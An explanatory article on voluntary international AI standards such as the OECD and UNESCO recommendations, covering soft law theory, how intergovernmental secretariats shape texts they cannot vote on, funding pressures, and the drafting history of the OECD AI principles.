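# Voluntary international AI standards and the role of intergovernmental secretariats

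## Intergovernmental organisations, their secretariats and soft law

Voluntary international AI standards are texts in which governments, and sometimes companies, declare how they intend to develop, use or regulate artificial intelligence, without taking on a legal duty to do so. Most international rules on AI are voluntary. Governments adopt them largely through intergovernmental organisations, which states set up by treaty and fund jointly to work on common problems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly wealthy states, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in November 2021. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, added a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. An intergovernmental organisation's permanent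 staff, called its secretariat, has no vote on such texts but does much of the drafting and follow-up.

### Members, organs and staff

In a headline such as "OECD calls for trustworthy AI", "OECD" can mean the member states, the body in which they make decisions, or the staff. These actors have different powers, and a good deal of confusion about international AI policy comes from treating them as one.

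The OECD's member states are the parties to its founding treaty (*Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development*, 1960). They make decisions in the Council, where every member has a seat. Under Article 7, all acts of the organisation derive from the Council. Committees of national officials prepare its work. On AI, these are the Digital Policy Committee and, below it, a Working Party on AI Governance. The OECD says the working party's members are mainly the officials in charge of AI policy in their own countries.

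The OECD Secretariat works for the members collectively. The Council appoints its head, the Secretary-General, for five years. The Secretary-General has no vote, but chairs the Council when the members' ambassadors meet and may submit proposals to it or to any other OECD body. Article 11 forbids the staff to seek or receive instructions from any government.

The OECD's booklet of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains the numbered provisions that the Council adopted, preceded by several pages of background. The Secretary-General takes responsibility for the publication, and according to a notice at the front, opinions in the added material do not necessarily reflect the official views of member countries.

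The United Nations and UNESCO have the same three layers. The press attributes General Assembly resolutions, speeches by the UN Secretary-General and policy briefs by UN staff to "the UN", though only the resolutions are acts of the member states. In 2019, UNESCO's member states, meeting in the General Conference, instructed the Director-General to prepare a text on AI ethics. According to Kaushik (2021), the Director-General convened an expert group to write a draft, government-designated specialists revised it, and the member states adopted the result.

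| Organisation | Members | Where they decide | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 states | Council | Secretariat in Paris |
| United Nations | 193 states | General Assembly, Security Council | Secretariat in New York |
| UNESCO | 193 states when it adopted its AI text | General Conference | Secretariat in Paris |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states | Committee of Ministers | Secretariat in Strasbourg |
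| G7 | 7 states, with the European Union taking part | Yearly leaders' summit | None |
| G20 | 19 states, the European Union and the African Union | Yearly leaders' summit | None |

(The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation. It is separate from the European Union, and it has nothing to do with the OECD's Council.)

The G7 and the G20 have no staff because they are not organisations in the legal sense. No treaty founded them, and they have no budget to pay staff. This was deliberate, as the leaders who began meeting in the 1970s wanted private talks among heads of government without a new bureaucracy. The presidency has rotated ever since, and the host country's officials prepare each year's meetings. This keeps the talks informal but makes follow-up harder, because a different country's officials take over each year.

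The G20 and the G7 therefore both draw on the OECD's work. In June 2019 G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles taken directly from the OECD text. The G7 created the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which the OECD hosts (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance*, 2026). GPAI combined its work with the OECD's in July 2024 and, by the OECD's count, had 46 member countries by February 2026. The Hiroshima Process, the G7 initiative behind the 2023 code of conduct, relies on the OECD to publish companies' reports on how they apply the code. The OECD benefits too, and one of its internal papers describes work with the G20 as a "strategic tool" for spreading its standards around the world.

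### How the OECD decides

Under Article 5 of its Convention, the OECD can take decisions, make recommendations, and conclude agreements with states and other organisations. A decision binds all members unless it provides otherwise, but under Article 6 it binds each member only once that member has completed its own constitutional procedures. Recommendations, including the 2019 AI text, are not legally binding, but the OECD classes them as political commitments and expects those who accept them to do their best to carry them out.

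Both kinds of act require the "mutual agreement of all the Members", unless the members agree unanimously on another rule for a special case. *Decision-making in the OECD* (2018), a short online explainer on the organisation's rules of procedure, describes mutual agreement as the absence of objection. This is a weaker requirement than unanimity, which needs every member to agree. Diplomats generally call it consensus.

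If 37 of the 38 current members favour a text and one objects, the text is not adopted. If that member abstains instead, the Council adopts the text, which applies to the other 37 but not to the abstaining state. A government that dislikes a draft can therefore block it, or abstain and let the others go ahead. Formally, an objection from Iceland has the same effect as one from the United States, although the political consequences of objecting may differ.

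States outside the OECD can also join a recommendation, and any state that has formally accepted one is an adherent. Agence Europe reported that 42 countries, including the United States but not China, backed the AI Recommendation when the Council adopted it. Of these, 36 were OECD members and six were not. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025 and is one of ten non-members to have done so, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025). Countries that want to become OECD members have less choice, because the terms of accession set out in an OECD document require them to accept all the organisation's substantive legal instruments, including recommendations.

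### Soft law on three scales

Soft law here means international commitments that states or companies formally adopt but that create no legal obligation. This yes-or-no test hides many differences between commitments. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) proposed three scales instead.

Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds an actor, so that the general rules and procedures of international law apply to its conduct. It is highest for an unconditional treaty duty and lowest when the parties expressly state that they intend no legal effect. Recommendations and guidelines are one step above the lowest level.

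Precision is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "do not drive recklessly". At the lowest level of precision, nobody can determine whether an act complies.

Delegation is the authority of third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. It is highest for courts with binding jurisdiction and regulators with enforcement powers. It is much lower for bodies that draft proposed conventions or monitor states and publish their findings, and lower still for forums that are only for negotiation.

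The scales vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and human rights, was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of the scales, because a definition that included it would make it impossible to ask whether legal form changes behaviour.

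The table places five AI texts on the three scales. The scores are rough judgements that follow the indicators in the paper, which is much older than any of the texts.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI (2019, revised 2023 and 2024) | Low: a recommendation | Low: many provisions apply only as "appropriate to the context" | Low to moderate: a committee writes guidance and reports to the Council |
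| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Low: a recommendation | Low to moderate: broad values, with a few sharp lines | Low: staff assist and follow up, and issue no rulings |
| Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | Low: voluntary for companies | Moderate: a list of actions, with the methods left open | Low: the OECD publishes company reports |
| A typical summit declaration | Low: a political statement | Usually low | None, or a forum for more talks |
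| Council of Europe AI convention (open for signature since 2024) | High, for states that ratify it | Low to moderate: general duties for each state to fill in | Low: the parties meet and report, with no court of their own |

The last row, the convention, is the binding contrast. The Council of Europe describes it as the first international treaty of its kind, but it differs clearly from the voluntary texts only in obligation. Abbott and colleagues gave an earlier European framework convention, on national minorities, the same profile of high obligation, low precision and low delegation, and in their usage such a treaty is partly soft law. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, call that a minority usage and reserve the term for non-binding rules. The narrower usage applies below, though the wider one is useful because binding rules are not necessarily strict.

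Governments can interpret a vague rule as they like unless some body has authority to interpret it, in which case vagueness enlarges that body's role. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that precision, a mark of high legalisation, may therefore be a mark of low delegation. At the 1998 conference on the International Criminal Court, for example, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime to avoid giving the court broad authority. The OECD's AI text is vague, and in its closing provisions the Council instructs the Digital Policy Committee to keep developing practical guidance on it. The authority belongs to a committee of governments, but such committees depend on secretariat staff to do the writing.

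### Why governments choose it

States routinely sign unenforceable agreements, including on matters they care about. This is puzzling under ordinary contract theory. Guzman and Meyer remark that it would be surprising to see General Motors sign such an agreement with its major suppliers.

Speed explains some choices of soft law, but not why governments that could ratify a treaty quickly also choose it. The OECD's digital committee agreed to form an expert group on AI in May 2018, and the Council adopted the finished Recommendation a year later, without needing ratification. Treaties can sit in a US Senate committee for decades. Guzman and Meyer think people overstate the importance of speed, and they have a point, because authoritarian governments and Westminster-style parliaments seldom hold up a treaty that the executive wants, and an American president has ways round the Senate.

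Sovereignty explains more of the preference for soft law. Abbott and colleagues observe that governments favour softer arrangements where they contest the norms and want to protect their autonomy. Guzman and Meyer explain the preference by the losses that follow a breach. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation and may suffer retaliation, but the injured state does not receive what the violator loses. Hard law therefore deters more breaches, but each breach causes a greater combined loss to the parties.

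A hypothetical example shows how soft law can leave the parties better off. Suppose a breach does 10 units of net harm. Under soft law, the chance of a breach is 30 per cent and sanctions add a further net loss of 2 units, so the expected joint loss is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6. Under hard law, the chance falls to 20 per cent but sanctions add 10 units, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4. The parties do better under soft law, even though they breach it more often. If a breach instead does 100 units of harm, the expected loss is 30.6 under soft law and 22 under hard law, so hard law is better. On this argument, the case for soft law weakens as the harm from a breach grows.

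Soft law can also be revised quickly. In October 2023 the OECD's digital committee approved a new definition of "AI system", partly to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The Council adopted it 23 days later. Few treaties could change a core definition that fast. Guzman and Meyer describe a less orderly kind of adaptability, in which a state departs from a rule it thinks outdated, faces little penalty because the rule is soft, and leads other states to follow. In the OECD's process, any member could have blocked the revision.

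Soft law can also include companies, which cannot become parties to a treaty among states. The OECD text contains a direct call for "AI actors", meaning the organisations and individuals that play an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, to apply its principles. The Hiroshima code is primarily for developers. Recognised groups representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community take part in the OECD's working party on AI.

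### The objection that it lets governments appear to act

A commitment that is so easy to make and break may be worth little. The international lawyer Prosper Weil, whom Guzman and Meyer quote, held that such obligations are "simply not law at all". The UNESCO text is the standard example. All 193 member states adopted it, including its provision that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some of those states were known to use AI for such surveillance.

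The example shows that a government could accept the text without changing its conduct, but not that a treaty would have done better. The same governments could have refused to sign a treaty or insisted on an exception for national security. Guzman and Meyer accept that soft law affects behaviour less than hard law, all else equal. They add that all else is often not equal, because a state that agrees to a non-binding form can ask for stronger content in return. The UNESCO line on surveillance may well be an example of this trade, with strong wording that survived because it bound no one. The OECD Recommendation looks much less like one, because it is non-binding and its content is still mostly vague.

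When governments praise flexibility, they tend to overlook a further drawback, which is that other states can withdraw as easily as they can.

The OECD Recommendation has no separate category for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability currently available. Its definition of an AI system covers spam filters as well as the most capable models in the world. It also does not provide for testing, reporting, verification or intervention by someone other than the developer, which is the kind of oversight at issue in disputes about frontier models. It does mention "human agency and oversight", but as a safeguard that AI actors should put in place themselves, and the human may be the developer's own employee. Enforceable outside oversight would require governments to delegate authority over models to a third party, and even the treaty in the table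 scores low on delegation.

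## How a secretariat influences rules on which it has no vote

Secretariat staff cannot vote, yet people who work with them often say that they shape the rules governments adopt. Set out as an argument, the claim runs as follows:

1. Staff write the drafts and prepare the agenda.
2. Staff know more about the subject than most national delegations.
3. Amending a draft costs a delegation more than accepting it.
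4. Therefore the final text departs from what the members would have written alone.

Premises 1 to 3 could all be true and the conclusion still false. Secretariat staff want governments to adopt their drafts, so they have good reason to write what the most powerful members will accept. Such a draft may pass without amendment even though the staff who wrote it had no influence on the outcome.

### Influence and anticipation

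Ege, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Under what conditions does bureaucracy matter*, proposed a three-part test of influence. Staff must have expressed a clear preference for a particular option and made visible efforts to defend it, and the final text must match it at least in part. A preference alone scores 0, a preference with visible effort 0.33, a partial match 0.66 and a full match 1. The scores are meant to reflect whether the decision would have been different had the staff been absent or acted differently. Circulating information does not count as influence, even if governments use it, because counting it would make it hard to find any case without influence.

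This test is demanding, but a case can still pass it when staff only anticipated a member state's objections. Suppose OECD staff hear privately that the United States will block any mention of outside audits of AI models. They propose a text without audits and defend it in committee, and the Council adopts it. The case scores 1, although the United States had settled the content before drafting began.

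Dates help to distinguish staff influence from staff anticipating what powerful members want. Anticipation is a weaker explanation if a memo records the staff's position before those members had formed one. The evidence of staff influence is stronger still if a powerful member first opposed a provision and later accepted it in wording the staff supplied. Changes of personnel also help, since the staff probably matter if the drafts change when a new director arrives and the governments stay the same. If the drafts change within weeks of an election that brings in a new government in Washington, the staff are probably following that government.

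Evidence is hardest to find about options that staff dropped before anyone outside the secretariat saw them. Staff who persuade national officials early on will also look as if they followed those officials, because by the time anyone records the governments' positions, they already match the staff's.

### The pen, the expertise and the cost of amending

OECD staff write much of the organisation's work on AI. Under the terms of reference for the OECD's network of AI experts, the Secretariat nominates each group's co-chairs, prepares agendas in consultation with them and drafts the reports. With the co-chairs' approval, it can invite extra experts where it thinks a group lacks an interest or a speciality. If the experts disagree, staff may still use the discussion in a report, but they must describe the disagreement neutrally. Under the same terms, however, reports should reflect what the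 group chose, the groups are purely advisory, and their work goes to committees of governments.

A secretariat that drafts a text does not always influence its content. Ege and colleagues found influence in one such case and none in another. The first was a 2017 strategy on climate change produced by the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN agency for food and farming. FAO staff led throughout, senior managers kept control of the final draft, and member states only asked some questions once they saw it. The second was a 2019 convention on recognising university qualifications, for which UNESCO staff were responsible for the first draft. Some governments saw the convention as UNESCO's own initiative, so the staff were anxious to appear impartial, and they cared more about reaching a decision than about a particular solution.

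The claim about expertise is true of many technical subjects. The OECD has about 3,500 staff, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Was ist die Organisation für wirtschaftliche Zusammenarbeit und Entwicklung (OECD)?* (2025), while a small country may have one official covering several committees. On AI, few delegations can match OECD staff in comparing dozens of national policies, but it is mostly the companies building frontier models that have knowledge of them. The staff's advantage is smallest over the governments of the countries where those companies are based, which have the most at stake and are better placed than the staff to obtain that knowledge.

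The effort of amending a draft could give a secretariat influence over the text. In a hypothetical example, strictness is scored from 0 to 10, every member wants a 4, and each finds contesting a draft as burdensome as accepting a text 1 point from its preference. Any draft between 3 and 5 then passes unchanged, so staff who want an 8 can write a 5 and get a text 1 point stricter than the members wanted.

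Now suppose half the members want 3 and the other half want 5, with the same costs. The members who want 3 won't contest drafts between 2 and 4, and those who want 5 won't contest drafts between 4 and 6. Only a draft at exactly 4 goes uncontested, so the staff have no choice about where to set it. They also have little choice if everyone wants 4 but one large member has enough lawyers and engineers to contest a draft at a cost of only 0.2. The staff then cannot go above 4.2.

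On this reasoning, staff have most room to influence rules when members broadly agree and nobody is watching closely. Ege and colleagues found evidence compatible with this when they re-examined the cases their main analysis could not explain. High salience, meaning that an issue matters a lot to the organisation's members, helped to explain the absence of staff influence. Ege and colleagues traced salience to how binding an instrument is and to its practical consequences. If they are right, staff should have more room on voluntary texts than on treaties, because governments have less reason to spend effort on a text that does not bind them.

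The example covers only drafts that nobody challenges. Once members start arguing, staff can gain influence in another way, by offering a compromise.

### Seventeen decisions in four agencies

Ege and colleagues studied FAO, UNESCO, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Labour Organization (ILO), where governments sit alongside employers and unions. They asked staff, governments and outside groups to name the most important recent policies, and then reconstructed 17 decisions from documents and interviews. Staff had influenced 11 of the decisions.

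The researchers then looked for combinations of conditions that regularly went with influence. Two conditions were whether the issue was complex, meaning it required specialist knowledge, and whether members contested it. The others concerned the staff. "Autonomy of will" is their ability to form their own preferences, which depends on a cohesive staff, independent leadership and in-house research. "Autonomy of action" is the formal power and resources to pursue those preferences.

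Secretariat staff generally had influence when an issue was both complex and contested, even if they had little autonomy. When an issue was only complex or only contested, they needed autonomy of will to have influence. Autonomy of action made no visible difference.

A 2016 ILO resolution on working conditions in global supply chains shows how staff can use disagreement. The collapse of the Rana Plaza factories in Bangladesh had put the subject on the agenda. ILO staff published a report on the gaps in existing rules, took care not to seem partisan, and secured a paragraph in the draft asking the ILO to review its own standards. They were also lucky that the employers' spokesperson made concessions at the last minute.

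The model accounts for 13 of the 17 decisions, but its finding about autonomy of will rests on FAO, the only agency that scored high on it. Staff influenced all five FAO decisions, compared with six of the twelve elsewhere. This difference may reflect something else about FAO. The interviews are another weakness because staff may overrate their own role, although Ege and colleagues believe that their strict criteria are more likely to understate influence.

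The researchers also surveyed the OECD, which would have filled an important gap because it scores high on both kinds of autonomy, but they dropped it when too few people replied. They limit their conclusions to UN agencies that work mainly on social policy.

### Four accounts of why staff matter

In *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006) treat member states as principals who grant conditional, revocable authority to an agent, the organisation. Agency slack is independent action by the agent that the principals do not want. It may be shirking, in which staff do less than they should, or slippage, in which they move policy towards their own preferences. Governments limit slack by writing detailed instructions, demanding reports, choosing suitable leaders and cutting budgets. All of this is harder when members disagree, because they have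 to agree before they can restrain the staff.

In *Rules for the World*, Barnett and Finnemore (2004) argue that secretariat staff derive their power from their authority as bureaucrats. Governments defer to staff who appear impartial, expert and committed to a shared purpose. By classifying problems, fixing the meaning of terms and spreading norms, staff can change what governments want. A definition of "AI system", for example, determines what later rules are about. Barnett and Finnemore also describe pathologies, in which an organisation's internal rules and culture lead its staff to act against its mission.

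The two accounts disagree about whether a secretariat's influence can be judged by comparing a text with what the members would have written alone. That comparison works only if members' preferences exist before the staff start work, as the delegation account generally assumes. If Barnett and Finnemore are right, staff may have shaped those preferences over years of meetings, and a text that matches them perfectly could still reflect deep influence. The accounts also disagree about the remedy. Closer reporting should reduce slack, but it does little about a shared vocabulary that the governments' own officials have come to use.

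Staff can use orchestration to influence rules despite their lack of power. *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) describes organisations that enlist willing intermediaries, support them with ideas or money, and work through them to influence states or companies that the organisations cannot command. The OECD's AI experts are plausible intermediaries. They are unpaid, many work for governments or companies, and the terms of reference call for them to act as "ambassadors" for their groups' work. A government that watches only the Secretariat's formal proposals could miss this influence. But intermediaries have their own aims, and staff who cannot command them may end up serving those aims.

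*Managers of global change* (Biermann and Siebenhüner, 2009) classifies influence by its effects. Cognitive influence changes what people know and believe, normative influence shapes negotiations and the resulting norms, and executive influence helps countries carry out what they have agreed. The book's framework chapter, *Studying the influence of international bureaucracies* (2009), describes staff as knowledge brokers and negotiation facilitators, among other roles. Ege and colleagues object to the cognitive category because they think it confuses spreading information, which staff can do, with having an effect on a decision.

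### Nine environmental bureaucracies and a wider review

Biermann and Siebenhüner's project used case studies to compare nine bureaucracies, from the World Bank to the small secretariats of environmental treaties. The researchers looked for explanations of each bureaucracy's influence in the structure of the problem it dealt with, in its formal powers and resources, and in its people and procedures.

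The secretariat of the ozone treaties was very small but powerful. Staff of the desertification convention kept the concept of "desertification" more prominent than it would otherwise have been. The climate secretariat worked in what Per-Olof Busch, who studied it, called a straitjacket, because governments deeply divided over climate policy left it no room for an agenda of its own. Across the cases, expertise, leadership, organisational culture and the nature of the problem explained more of the secretariats' influence than formal design did.

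The OECD's environment directorate, the subject of Busch's (2009) *The OECD environment directorate: the art of persuasion and its limitations*, is the closest precedent for the organisation's work on AI. The directorate could not compel governments, and its influence came largely from the concepts and analysis that the OECD's economists circulated. Most of this influence is cognitive, so much of it would not count under Ege and colleagues' test until someone traced it to a particular decision. That test seems too strict for an organisation whose main product is analysis, but it does guard against treating every widely quoted OECD report as a change in policy.

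The climate case fits poorly with the findings of Ege and colleagues, who found that staff had more influence when policy was both complex and contested, as climate policy was. Salience may explain the difference, since governments watched the climate talks so closely that staff had little chance to mediate on their own terms. Hickmann and colleagues found that the secretariat gained more room to act after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, with the permission of governments that had lost collective leadership. The oversight of frontier models is also complex and contested, and is now highly salient, so these studies give no clear basis for predicting how much influence staff would have over it.

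In 2016, Eckhard and Ege reviewed 83 books and articles from 50 years of research. They found general agreement that international bureaucrats influence policy, and that their influence varies with the political salience and scope of a decision. Researchers still disagreed about the mechanisms and about how bureaucrats behave. The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests, because not all of the studies aimed to establish cause and effect, and scholars who study secretariats may prefer cases in which the staff did something notable. The literature makes it implausible that staff never influence policy, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of how often they do.

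### Leaders, money and exit

Governments choose the heads of secretariats, so a head who hopes for reappointment has reason to be cautious. The OECD Secretary-General drafts the budget and distributes it among the directorates, but the Council appoints the Secretary-General, normally by consensus, so a candidate whom a large member strongly opposes is unlikely to succeed. Mathias Cormann, a former Australian finance minister, is serving a second term that runs to 2031. At the United Nations, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a candidate for Secretary-General. António Guterres, the current Secretary-General, leaves at the end of 2026. Ege and colleagues expect heads who rose through the staff to act more independently than diplomats from a member state.

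Money gives governments a more continuous form of control. Assessed contributions are dues that members owe under an agreed scale. Voluntary contributions are extra payments, which donors often earmark for particular projects. The OECD's *Financial Statements of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (2024) give these figures:

| Year | Assessed | Voluntary | Voluntary share of the two |
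|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €321.3 million | €268.0 million | 45% |
| 2023 | €329.8 million | €303.7 million | 48% |

In November 2025 the Austrian Parliament said voluntary contributions made up more than half of the OECD's budget. Such percentages are easy to misread because their bases can differ. The OECD's *Secretary-General's Report to Ministers 2019* (2019) described voluntary contributions as "equivalent to around half of the budget", but they were additional to that budget, which was €386 million. In 2023 they made up 37 per cent of total revenue, which also includes pension contributions and sales of publications.

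Earmarked money changes who controls the staff. Council members must agree on the core budget together, whereas a single government can pay for a project it likes. This favours rich members with strong views. It may also give staff some freedom, since they can look for a donor for work that the members as a whole would not have prioritised.

The United States has long been the OECD's largest contributor, paying roughly a fifth of assessed contributions. It is also assessed 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget. Massoud (2026), in *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'*, reported that the UN ended 2025 with a record $1.56 billion in unpaid dues. At the end of January 2026, the United States owed $2.196 billion on the regular budget and more than $4.6 billion in all, around 95 per cent of everything members owed. The UN cannot borrow from banks, and salaries take about 70 per cent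 of its regular budget, so a shortage of cash soon affects staffing. An organisation that cannot fill its posts has fewer people to write drafts and less expertise.

In January an official warned that the UN might have to close its New York headquarters by August and cancel the September meeting of world leaders. The leaders did meet, but the cash shortage persisted. At the end of April, members owed about $2.8 billion in regular-budget dues (Hindustan Times, *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*). In June the General Assembly overhauled a rule that had forced the UN to return unspent money it had never received (Global Issues, *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026). The United States paid nothing in 2025 and $160 million in February 2026. In August the White House told Congress that it would pay another $850 million, including $725 million in membership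 dues (LB.ua, *США виплатять ООН 850 мільйонів доларів закривши частину 5-мільярдного боргу*, 2026, citing the Associated Press). Guterres has since proposed a 2027 budget of $3.3 billion, 1.2 per cent below the 2026 level. Savings alone will not end the cash crisis, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

A government can also withhold money without leaving the organization. FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) lists no US payment for 2026 by 31 August, and total US debts of $156 million plus €102 million. FAO's staff were the most consistently influential in Ege and colleagues' study. The study's measure of autonomy of will does not include money, and a secretariat can have clear preferences but lack the funds to pursue them.

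The United States has both withheld money from international organisations and withdrawn from them. In 2025 it began a review of which organisations to leave, and the administration proposed pausing most assessed and all voluntary contributions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Center for Global Development found that the itemised US budget for international organisations, excluding development banks, fell from $4.0 billion for 74 organisations in 2024 to $1.0 billion for 25 in the 2026 request, with more to follow after the review. By 2026 the United States had withdrawn from more than 30 UN entities, according to Legis1's summary of a later Congressional Research Service report.

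The United States left the WHO in January 2026. It gave UNESCO notice in July 2025 but remains a member until 31 December 2026, because UNESCO's constitution delays a withdrawal until the end of the year after notice is given. It is still in the OECD, and American business has reasons to want it to stay. Whitney Baird, who heads the United States Council for International Business, argues that strong engagement helps the country lead policy debates there.

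A member state's threat to leave or to stop paying works best when the state doesn't have to carry it out. Secretariat staff who take the threat seriously will drop the offending passage themselves, which leaves little trace in the documents. Leaving is less effective because the state gives up its seat. The United States had withdrawn from UNESCO before November 2021 and did not return until 2023, and 193 states adopted the AI text without it. A state that left the OECD would also lose its power to block a text by objecting.

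## How the OECD and UNESCO principles were drafted

The idea for the OECD's AI principles came from a member government, Japan. When Japan chaired the G7 in 2016, its communications ministry gave the other ministers a list of eight items that guidelines for AI developers might cover: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The transcript of the Internet Governance Forum's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records Makiko Yamada, who ran that discussion for Japan, describing the list in Berlin.

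After the G7 meeting, Japan encouraged the OECD to analyse AI and hold events on it. The OECD held a foresight forum on AI that year and a conference in Paris in 2017, which Japan supported and more than 300 people attended. Karine Perset, an official in the OECD Secretariat, said in Berlin that these events had led to fairly broad agreement on the need for high-level principles. Japan had a written list before the OECD started work, which suggests that staff did not invent the project, but the dates don't show how far staff steered the resulting agreement.

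### The expert group

In May 2018, the OECD's digital committee agreed to form an expert group and planned a draft Recommendation for 2019, so governments had chosen a non-binding form before the experts met. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a note on the group's first meeting that September by the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), already gives a Council Recommendation as the goal.

The OECD lists 55 members of the expert group. Thirty-one belonged to 23 national delegations, and two worked for the European Commission. Nine came through the four bodies that the OECD recognises as representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community. The other 13 were invited experts, whom the Secretariat helped choose. One of them, Pam Dixon, ran the World Privacy Forum, an American research group. In *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (2019),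 the Forum thanks OECD officials for inviting it first to the expert group and then to the committee's own meetings.

Under the OECD's 2024 terms of reference for its expert groups, each member country and each of the four recognised bodies may nominate two members per group. In 2018, Korea and the United States had three people each and business had four. The newer limit changes little, because extra people can join as observers, who differ from members only in having lower priority for seats at in-person meetings.

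Wonki Min, a Korean vice-minister, chaired both the expert group and the intergovernmental committee that had created it and would receive its advice. Two subgroups worked on concepts. A Slovenian computer scientist and a Mexican telecoms regulator moderated the subgroup on what counts as AI. An official of the US National Science Foundation and a research director at INRIA, France's public computing research institute, moderated the subgroup on the lifecycle of an AI system. The full group met twice in Paris, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019 and in Dubai in February.

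### From the experts' proposal to the Council's text

The committee approved a draft Recommendation on 15 March 2019, at most six weeks after the Dubai meeting. Accounts differ on who wrote it. The OECD's official history says the drafting took place "in" the committee and drew on the experts' final document, but it does not name an author. Audrey Plonk, who headed the Secretariat's digital economy policy division, told the Berlin session that her division had developed the principles. *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had two people in the group, credits "the OECD" with reviewing the experts' proposals and developing them into the final text.

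These accounts are consistent if staff did most of the writing and governments decided what to accept. None of them describes what the staff wanted, so the case cannot pass the test of influence that Ege and colleagues proposed.

Some of the experts wanted a stronger text than the OECD adopted. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and a civil society member of the group, publicly urged the OECD to adopt a "bold" framework a few days before the committee met (EPIC, 2019). The OECD's civil society council was promoting the Universal Guidelines for AI, which more than 250 experts and 60 associations had endorsed. Those guidelines would prohibit secret profiling and forbid governments from keeping a general-purpose score on each citizen, whereas the OECD Recommendation contains no prohibitions.

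The OECD (2019) published the experts' work as *Scoping the OECD AI principles* in November, six months after the Council had adopted the Recommendation. Because of that delay, it is weaker evidence of what the experts handed over in February than a dated draft would be. Still, a comparison with the Council's text is instructive on two provisions:

- **The definition of an AI system.** Both versions describe a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, with varying levels of autonomy. The experts also explained the mechanism. A system uses input from people or machines to perceive an environment, turns those perceptions into a model, and draws inferences from the model. The Council left this part out. Its definition is easier to read, but it arguably covers a spreadsheet with a forecasting formula.
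- **The lifecycle.** The Council kept the experts' four phases, which run from design, data and models through verification and deployment to operation and monitoring.

Controllability, which was on Japan's 2016 list, has no separate heading in the adopted text. It appears instead as an example of a safeguard, the "capacity for human determination".

The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the six non-members that accepted it along with the 36 members: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

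The five principles apply to everyone involved with AI, especially those who build or run it. The first is about inclusive growth and well-being, and the second about human rights and fairness. The third is that systems should be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge their results. The fourth is that systems should work reliably and safely, and the fifth is that the people and organisations behind them should be accountable. What is expected under each principle depends on the context and the state of the art, except for the first, which is too general to need this qualifier. The five recommendations to governments are to invest in research, foster a digital ecosystem for AI, shape policy that helps bring trustworthy systems into use, prepare workers for change, and co-operate internationally.

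### The G20's version

Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019. Yoichi Iida, the official who led its talks on AI, was about to become chair of the OECD's digital committee. When Perset told the Berlin session that the G20 had committed to "similar" principles, Iida corrected her, saying they were identical.

In their statement of 9 June (date from Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019), G20 ministers used the same wording as the OECD, but they supported the five principles and only took note of the five recommendations. Diplomats use "takes note" when they do not want to imply agreement. The G20's governments thus endorsed the principles, which apply mostly to AI developers and users, but not the recommendations, which apply to governments.

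Borrowing the OECD text was quick, and it brought in China and India, which had sent nobody to the expert group. At the same Berlin session, Robert Strayer, a US State Department official, praised the OECD principles as the shared values of democracies and contrasted them with China's use of facial recognition and prison camps. China had endorsed the same principles five months earlier. Its government may never have meant to follow them, or the principles may be broad enough for it to think that it does. Either way, the G20's endorsement is poor evidence that the US and China agreed on how to use AI.

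### How the definition of an AI system travelled

The OECD gives a reason for each change its Council made to the definition of an AI system in November 2023. Objectives may now be explicit or implicit, because people do not always state them. The definition now mentions input, which may come from humans or machines. The Council added "content" to the list of outputs so that the definition clearly covers generative AI, and replaced "real" with "physical" for clarity and to match other international texts. The definition also refers to adaptiveness, because some systems keep changing after deployment.

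The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, and the Council of Europe's convention now also contain much the same definition.

| Clause | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Council of Europe convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | Same | Same | Same |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
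| Mechanism | None | "infers, from the input it receives" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
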